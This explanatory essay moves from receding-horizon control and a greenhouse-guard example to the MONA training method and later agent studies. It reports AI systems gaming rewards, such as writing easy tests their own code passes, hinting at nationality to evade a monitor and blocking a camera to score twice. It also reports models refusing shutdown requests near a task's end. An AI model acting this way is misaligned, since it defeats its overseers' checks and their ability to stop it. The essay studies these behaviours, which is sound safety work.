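Control engineers often use short plans for jobs that have no end. In receding-horizon (or rolling-horizon) control, a computer running a chemical plant might plan the next hour, carry out the first minute of the plan, take new measurements and plan the next hour again. But a plan that looks perfect for the hour can still leave the plant in a state that makes an accident in minute 61 unavoidable.

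Engineers prevent this with a terminal constraint, which requires every plan to end in a chosen set of states, X. They choose X so that every state in it is acceptable and allows some permitted action that keeps the plant in X. If the computer has a valid plan now, it will also have one a minute later, because it can follow the rest of the old plan and add one more action that keeps the plant in X. The same reasoning applies at every later step, so the computer never runs out of valid plans, provided its model of the plant is accurate enough.

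A greenhouse guard could work the same way. Suppose the heater burns 10 litres of oil a day, and oil ordered today arrives overnight. A guard with a one-day term and 10 litres in the tank has no reason to order more. If it has to hand over at least 10 litres to the next guard, in the tank or on order, it orders 10 litres every day, and so does each guard after it. The heating can continue indefinitely, although no guard plans beyond the next handover. A similar rule would give a shift supervisor at a nuclear plant a reason to order diesel that won't arrive until next week.

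A terminal constraint can fail to make any guard repair the dam. Suppose each guard must leave the next one with at least a 95% chance of keeping the greenhouse safe for a year. With the dam unrepaired and no other threats, that chance is 99%, so the guard and all its successors can leave the dam alone. The constraint works well against tanks that run dry and parts that wear out, because these leave the greenhouse in a visibly worse state, but a steady 1% annual threat looks the same at every handover. Raising the required chance to 99.5% would force the guard to repair the dam.

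Engineers can also add a terminal cost, which is a penalty for the losses expected after a plan ends. If the greenhouse is still standing after the first year and nobody has repaired the dam, the expected loss over the following 29 years is about 25 units. A guard that incurs this penalty at handover values the repair at 26 units, just as a guard with a 30-year term does. But someone still has to look 30 years ahead to calculate the penalty.

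The table compares the guards.

| Guard | Value it puts on repairing the dam | Pays 3 units for the repair? |
|---|---|---|
| Counts one year | 1 | no |
| Counts 30 years | 26 | yes |
| Values its own later terms, with a 50% chance of renewal each year | 2 | no |
| Values its own later terms, with a 90% chance of renewal each year | 9 | yes |
| Counts one year, but must leave the next guard a 95% chance of success | 1 | no |
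| Counts one year, but pays for the expected loss it leaves behind | 26 | yes |

### Training with a short horizon and a far-sighted judge

A training method called MONA (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) divides the work between an AI system and its overseer in a similar way. It is meant to prevent reward hacking, in which a system earns a high reward by doing something its designers didn't want. It was designed mainly for hacks that take several steps, since people may not understand a multi-step plan well enough to object to it.

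Ordinary reinforcement learning trains a system to maximise its present reward plus all its later ones. MONA, which stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", trains each action only on

immediate reward + approval.

The approval is an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later, and it must not depend on what actually happens afterwards. The system can still learn to take steps whose benefits come much later, but only if the overseer can see why they would help. Farquhar and colleagues prove that when the system chooses an action under this rule, it has no incentive to control later states or rewards. It may still have an incentive to mislead the overseer.

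Their first test closely resembles Barak and Edelman's example. A language model wrote tests for a programming problem, then wrote code that had to pass them. It earned a reward for correct tests, but not for thorough ones. With ordinary training, it learned to write very easy tests and then code that passed them without solving the problem. With MONA, it earned a lower measured reward, but its code did much better on separate, high-quality tests. Both versions received the same rewards for the same steps and differed only in whether training on the tests took account of the later reward for the code. So Barak and Edelman were right that it matters whether training rewards each task separately.

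In another test, the model had to rewrite a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decide on the loan using only the rewritten version. Farquhar and colleagues built the data so that nationality always predicted the correct answer, while the applicant's finances did so only 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The ordinarily trained model learned to hint at it through tone, for example by describing the same finances more doubtfully for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. The model trained with MONA didn't, and scored about as well as possible without knowing the nationality.

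The remaining test varied the horizon. An agent on a small grid earned 1 point for pushing a box into a hole and lost 0.01 points for every step. A camera ended the game when it detected a box going in. The agent could block the camera with one box, then push both in and score twice, which was worthwhile if it took fewer than 100 extra steps. Agents trained with long enough horizons learned to do this, but agents trained with a horizon of one step didn't. When Farquhar and colleagues made the overseer's estimates less accurate, the agents needed a longer horizon to do the job properly, so a short horizon works best when the overseer's estimates are accurate.

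The safety benefit disappeared when approval depended on outcomes. In one version of the loan test, Farquhar and colleagues calculated approval by having a fixed copy of the model make the decision and checking the result, and the model went back to hinting at nationality. This fits Christiano's concern that judging a system by later results can restore the incentives that a short horizon was meant to remove.

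MONA also has a multi-step version, which adds up the rewards for several steps and then adds the overseer's approval at the end, much like a short plan with a terminal cost. As with the dam, the system can ignore the distant future only because someone else has put a value on it.

The experiments were small, as the language model tests had only two steps and the longer test took place on a toy grid. MONA doesn't prevent hacks that take a single step, so each step must be too small for the system to do serious harm within it. For a very fast or capable system, that might mean very small steps. Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend the method for today's systems, since it may also stop them from finding good strategies that people don't understand. They also warn that a system might still pursue long-term plans for reasons unrelated to these rewards.

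### Evidence from current agents

MONA limits the time horizon an agent is optimized over during training, but it doesn't tell a trained agent how long to protect something. No published experiment from 2025 or 2026 seems to give an agent a protection goal and vary only the stated duration. Researchers could test the effect of duration by asking an agent to keep a server running for a day, a year or indefinitely, and recording which threats it investigates and whether it tries to stop them at their source.

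The closest experiments concern goals other than protection. *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025) describes repeated games in which models chose whether to cooperate with an opponent or betray it. The chance that a game would end after each round varied between runs. Google's Gemini mentioned the time horizon in 94% of its explanations, and OpenAI's model in 76%. In one run, the chance of ending was 75%, which gave a selfish player good reason to betray its opponent because little future cooperation was at stake. Yet OpenAI's model mentioned the horizon in only 30% of its explanations in that run, and it kept cooperating even though it did badly as a result. An agent given a short horizon may therefore not take it into account.

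An agent may also resist stopping because a short task is about to end. *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) tested how seven models responded to shutdown requests inserted at different points in recorded tasks. On a set of software repairs, the models failed to comply 0.3% of the time when the request came near the beginning and 1.2% when it came near the end. For DeepSeek V4 Pro, the rate rose from 1.6% to 6.1%. In 14% of non-compliant cases, the model's stated reason was that it had nearly finished.

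The pattern was different on a set of command-line tasks, where non-compliance peaked at 4.5% around the middle and fell to 1.9% at the end, largely because one model, Qwen 3.8 27B, became less likely to call the request suspicious. Biyani and colleagues measured progress by the number of messages, not by time. They found that a model with a bounded task sometimes refuses to stop, but they didn't vary the length of the tasks, so their results don't show whether a longer task would make it refuse more often.
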